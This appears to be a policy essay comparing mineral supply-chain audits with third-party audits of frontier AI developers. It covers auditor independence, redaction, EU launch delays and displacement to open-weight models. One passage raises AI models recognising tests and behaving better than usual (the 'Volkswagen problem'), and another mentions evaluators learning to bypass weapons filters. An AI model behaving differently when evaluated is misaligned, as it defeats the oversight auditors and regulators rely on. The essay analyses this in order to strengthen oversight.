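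Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. This is much better evidence than anything in the minerals record, because the researchers chose the plants at random and measured the effect on pollution itself.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and reported more truthfully under the new ones. Dishonest auditors therefore cannot be the only reason the old system failed.

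Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which of the changes mattered most, because they introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business, even with some repeat measurements. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

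### What carries over to a small field

The Gujarat trial involved 42 audit firms in its first year. Frontier AI has only a few developers and not many more organisations that can examine them. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

Random assignment among three auditors is less useful than among 42, because each auditor would soon be assigned the same developer again. It would still stop a developer from picking a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one. That protection is arguably more important in a small market, because an auditor with five possible clients risks losing a fifth of its market if it offends one, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could look for another factory to audit.

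A central fund can work in a small market. Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and it could collect auditors' fees in the same way. The current ban on paying auditors for a particular result helps, but the main problem remains that an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

Refusing money does not make a reviewer fully independent. METR does not need Anthropic's fees, but it needs Anthropic's permission to see unpublished evidence, and a developer that disliked a review could decline the next one. A legal right of access would protect METR's independence better than a new source of funding would.

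Rwandan exporters that ITSCI suspended could turn to a rival tagging scheme, and under the Illinois law a developer could replace a strict auditor every year. California will require auditors to be registered, but a developer could still choose the most lenient one on the register. An inexpensive improvement would be to require developers to disclose why they changed auditors and whether they had disagreed with the previous one. American listed companies already have to do this when they change their financial auditors.

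Rechecks are harder to copy in AI audits. A second laboratory can measure emissions from the same chimney, and a second evaluator could rerun a test on the same model or recount a survey. But no instrument can measure whether the opinions of 16 employees justify calling a risk "very low". Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work for test results but not for the judgements that matter most. If the risk is a rare catastrophe, nobody may ever learn which auditor underestimated it.

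The plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear the regulator that received the auditors' reports. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the sample. The plants probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. A $1 million fine is a much weaker threat to a frontier developer, so better audits in Illinois may do more to improve the information about developers than to improve their conduct.

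### Beyond the documents

Smelter auditors worked mainly from paperwork, far from the mines where the harm happened. AI auditors can do better because they can test the model itself, and METR was able to accept Anthropic's conclusion because it had run its own tests. The Illinois law gives the auditor access to "materials" but does not mention running the model, so it does not clearly provide for such testing. An auditor could argue that testing is reasonably necessary to check whether safeguards work as promised in the framework, but a developer could reply that its records are enough.

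For AI, the nearest equivalent of the mine is often inside the company, where staff use powerful models before anyone outside has seen them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by AVERI and others, calls for audits to cover this internal use, along with security and how managers make safety decisions. Four companies gave METR access in early 2026, which shows that such work is possible, and the Assure Act could make it routine.

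An audit can still miss problems if it doesn't extend far enough along the supply chain. An outside contractor built the tests in which Anthropic's models entered real companies' systems, and an auditor who examined only Anthropic's own computers could have missed the mistake in the tests' set-up. Auditors should therefore be able to examine contractors that run the developer's models.

An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, a problem that does not arise with minerals. Rozenshtein and Brundage call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests. Continuous monitoring and samples of training records, both part of Level 2, would make such behaviour harder to hide but would not rule it out. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that models are changing faster than the methods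 for evaluating them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### Security and trade secrets

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure. Developers have good reasons for caution. An evaluator who learns how to get past a biological weapons filter holds dangerous information, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. Developers also spend large sums on training methods that a rival could copy from an auditor's notes, and because the field is small, the auditor may well go on to work for a rival.

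These are reasons to control auditors' access rather than refuse it. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' notes and copies and require them to work on the company's premises. This protects secrets but somewhat weakens the audit, because an auditor without notes will struggle to check a claim later or defend a finding that the company disputes. Government testers with security clearances could handle the most dangerous material. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests pairing an organisation such as RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with one with expertise in civil rights.

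In its assessment of the four companies, METR addressed the problem of redactions in published reports by stating that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still can't see what was removed, but they know that someone outside the company has looked at it and does not think it changes the result.

The Illinois law is weaker here because it lets the developer redact the auditor's report before sending it to the state. Even if the attorney general asks for the report, the developer may withhold trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions, but the auditor does not have to confirm that they leave the findings unchanged. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies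 more than people, and an audit whose worst findings can be hidden even from the attorney general would come close to that.

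## Whether rules on AI would cause withdrawal or displacement

After 2010, many buyers stopped buying minerals from Congo, militias turned to gold, and some ore reached smelters through places where company law allows secrecy. Rules on AI could backfire in similar ways. Developers might keep products out of a strict market, customers might switch from careful developers to careless ones, and criminals might move to models that no regulator can reach.

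Developers have delayed or withheld products in Europe, but mostly because of privacy and competition law. There is no good evidence yet that careful developers have lost customers because of safety rules. The danger from models that the rules don't cover is more serious, because anyone can download models that are only months behind the best ones.

### Launches delayed or withheld in Europe

The best evidence is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). GovAI examined the causes of 68 cases, evidently the EU and UK cases combined, and attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation.

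Most of that regulation was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays. But the act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months covered by the data, and the EU could not yet enforce them. The researchers caution that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026).

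The causes of these cases are less certain than their number. GovAI worked from public sources and calls its attributions tentative. It puts only nine cases down to problems such as a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product, but a company with an unfinished product has a reason to blame a regulator instead.

Unclear rules may have done more damage than strict ones. The EU and the UK have nearly the same data protection law, but Arnal, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, points out that the UK quickly decided Meta could train its model on users' public posts. European regulators took months to issue an opinion on this. McKay reported in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* that the assistant reached the EU in March 2025 with little more than text chat in six languages. Buyers left Congo during a similar period of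 uncertainty.

These delays were mostly mild and became rarer. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the top-ranked model, though developers there could build on it from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK.

Small companies may be struggling more with the rules. In a survey covered by Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small tech companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements. In some of these cases, the rules may be working as intended, since a feature that fails a safety check probably should not launch.

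### Apple's reasons for withholding Siri AI

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it would leave its new assistant, Siri AI, out of that year's iPhone and iPad software in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple says the act would force it to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without proper protection. It also says that it offered a safer system, to be phased in over 18 months, and that the European Commission rejected every proposal.

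The Commission's spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The talks were private, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

Apple planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU. Rules about the AI model itself would apply on Macs too, so they are probably not the obstacle. The DMA's platform duties cover the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's, which supports Apple's explanation. Delaying Siri AI on iPhones and iPads is also consistent with Apple applying pressure where European customers would notice it most. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman sees the delay as such pressure and thinks about five more months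 is the best case.

According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers believed that Google, Apple and Meta held back earlier AI products to make a political point. The companies said they were being prudent. A company that announces it is staying out of a market is also bargaining with the regulator, so its announcement is weak evidence of what the law would cost it.

### Models that went offline because of Washington

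The closest parallel to the withdrawal from Congo resulted from US government action. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release because of its hacking abilities. It shared Mythos with selected organisations and later released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the US government intervened over a claimed way around the safeguards, and both models went offline worldwide.

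CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) describes this as a government order to take the models down. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports more specifically that the government restricted access by foreign nationals, and that Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it could not reliably comply. GovAI also attributes the shutdown to export controls. If AFP is right, Anthropic was in much the same position as an electronics company in 2011, because it could not separate the users it had to exclude from the rest and so excluded everyone.

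That month OpenAI also limited the first release of a new model to the United States. GovAI concludes that American national security policy may now limit European access to the best models more than regulation does. The EU eventually got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, but months late, according to Euronews (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

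### Refusing the Code without leaving

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's Code of Practice in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). Meta refused, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta was still not on the list, nor were DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other big Chinese developers.

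Refusing to sign the EU's code of practice is a much smaller step than withdrawing from the market, because the AI Act applies either way. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance by other means and gives up the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. If safety duties drove developers away, xAI would have left out the safety chapter and signed the other two.

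Meta's stated reason is hard to test. The company might sincerely think the Code goes too far, or it might want to wait to see how strictly the EU will enforce the AI Act before committing itself.

A developer could also restructure its products so that fewer obligations apply. The AI Act exempts genuinely free and open models from some documentation requirements, and Meta had not decided in October whether to publish the weights of its new flagship, Muse Wonder, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Meta would probably gain little from it for a model this capable. Meta's record also does not suggest that it is using openness to avoid the rules, since it has published the weights of a small model and kept its flagships closed.

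No frontier developer appears to have moved its offices or its training to another country to escape a safety law. Moving would not help much, because the AI Act applies to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and New York's law will apply to large developers whose models are deployed in the state. A developer cannot easily hide the sale of a chatbot to millions of Europeans, whereas a tantalum trader could hide a purchase behind a company in a legal haven.

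### Careful developers and their rivals

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause partly because it feared losing ground to less careful rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down and wants an antitrust waiver to let developers coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Without a waiver, a court could treat an agreement between rivals to delay their products as illegal collusion.

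A law that binds all the leading developers avoids much of this problem, because none of them loses ground to the others by obeying it and they don't need an agreement among themselves. They can still lose ground to developers that the law does not cover or that ignore it.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Anthropic's recent flagship, Opus 4.8, in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A customer who switched to Kimi may have just wanted a cheaper model. Nobody appears to have measured how many customers leave a developer because of its safeguards, and doing so would be difficult because price and quality change at the same time.

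### The gap between closed and open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. These models matter most for displacement because criminals can turn to them if Anthropic or OpenAI blocks their access.

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open ones. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for hacking. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *How far behind are open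 models* compares results on 17 tests.

| Source | What it measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
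| UK AISI, in Semafor | Hacking, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide to general ability, since a developer cannot train a model on questions it has not seen. Rankings can also mislead about danger. Kimi K3 did well with ordinary users, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest leading models on hacking tests.

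It is not clear that the gap is closing. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months, slightly less than the current four.

Even so, a gap of half a year is short. According to CEPS, the UK institute found that an early version of Mythos completed expert-level hacking tasks more than 70% of the time. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model that good by about the start of 2027. Rules that bind only closed models would then have delayed public access to that capability. Such a delay is quite valuable against hacking because defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws first. It is less valuable against biological weapons because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in six months.

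This would happen without any new rule, so it is not displacement in itself. Displacement would mean rules pushed developers or dangerous users towards open models. There is no public count of how many blocked users switch, and open-weight developers have their own commercial reasons to publish.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no common standard for when a developer should publish the weights of an advanced model. The EU's Code acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after publication, so it concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release. Acting before release is right, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, has signed the Code, while the Chinese developers at the top of the open-weight rankings have not.

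### How much displacement would cancel the benefit

Suppose developers covered by a rule have 80% of the market and a risk of 1 per unit of use, while other developers have the remaining 20% and twice the risk per unit. The total risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

Now the rule makes the covered developers add safeguards that halve their risk. If no customers move, the total falls to 0.8. If a share *x* of the whole market moves to the other developers, the total is

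(0.8 − *x*) × 0.5 + (0.2 + *x*) × 2 = 0.8 + 1.5*x*.

This stays below 1.2 unless *x* is more than about 0.27, so the rule would do more harm than good only if the covered developers lost more than about 27 percentage points of the market, a third of their business.

The result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work.

| Reduction in the covered developers' risk | Total risk if nobody moves | Movement that cancels the benefit |
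|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.12 | 7 points |
| 50% | 0.80 | 27 points |
| 90% | 0.48 | 38 points |

If a rule mostly produces paperwork, displacement can easily cancel its benefit, because the benefit is small and the paperwork could still annoy some customers into leaving. Effective safeguards can have a net benefit even with much more displacement, although they may also drive more people away.

These numbers are invented, and the assumption that risk is spread evenly over all use particularly favors the rule. Most people who use AI to write emails are not dangerous, whichever model they use. Suppose all the covered developers' risk comes from attackers who make up 1% of the market, and that these attackers are also twice as dangerous elsewhere. The rule then fails once a third of them move, which is a third of 1% of the market. Attackers also have the most reason to move, since the safeguards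 exist to stop them. A regulator could easily miss the rule's failure because so few customers would have left.

The sum may be too pessimistic in another way. An open-weight model without safeguards could be less dangerous than a newer closed model with them, because it is worse at the task. For the hardest attacks, pushing people towards older models might reduce the risk.

The sum also assumes that harm grows with use, which is reasonable for fraud but not for a single catastrophe. One group with one copy of a capable model might be able to cause a pandemic. If a downloadable model can already give that group the help it needs, market shares hardly matter, and safeguards on other models will not remove the danger.

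### Where Congo is a poor guide

Tin from Congo is the same as tin from Indonesia once it is smelted, so buyers could easily stop buying from Congo. AI models are less interchangeable. A company that has built its software around one model has to retest that software before switching, and there may be no equal substitute for the most difficult work. This should slow displacement among ordinary customers. It does less to stop a criminal who only needs a model that is good enough. Downloaded models, unlike ore, can also be copied without limit.

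A phone brand could stop sourcing minerals from Congo and keep all its customers, but an AI developer that leaves the EU gives up its customers there. This much larger loss is probably the main reason to expect less withdrawal in AI than in minerals, and the record of short and increasingly rare delays supports that expectation.

Congo has thousands of mines, many of them remote, while only a handful of companies can build the most capable AI models. A regulator can identify all of these companies, and a rule that covers them leaves out few closed models. But each exception matters more than it does in mining, because anyone can obtain a dangerous model once a leading developer publishes it, whereas one mine outside a tagging scheme usually has little effect on the world's tantalum supply.

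The people harmed by withdrawal are also very different. Congolese miners and their families had no vote in the country whose law drove buyers away. Europeans who wait a few months for an AI assistant lose some convenience and perhaps some business, and they can complain to politicians who need their votes. Late access could be more serious for hospitals or power companies that need a strong model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. But the miners suffered much worse harm, and a lawmaker who hesitates to regulate AI because of what happened to them is treating the two harms as comparable.

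The worst AI catastrophes have not happened, so researchers cannot count them as they counted violence in eastern Congo. They could do similar studies of more common harms. Developers already ban accounts for hacking and fraud, and investigators sometimes learn which model an attacker used. If developers and investigators regularly published these figures, with separate counts for closed and open-weight models, researchers could check whether misuse shifted between the two after a new rule took effect. A shift in fraud would not prove that would-be bomb makers had also switched models, but it would be the earliest warning available.
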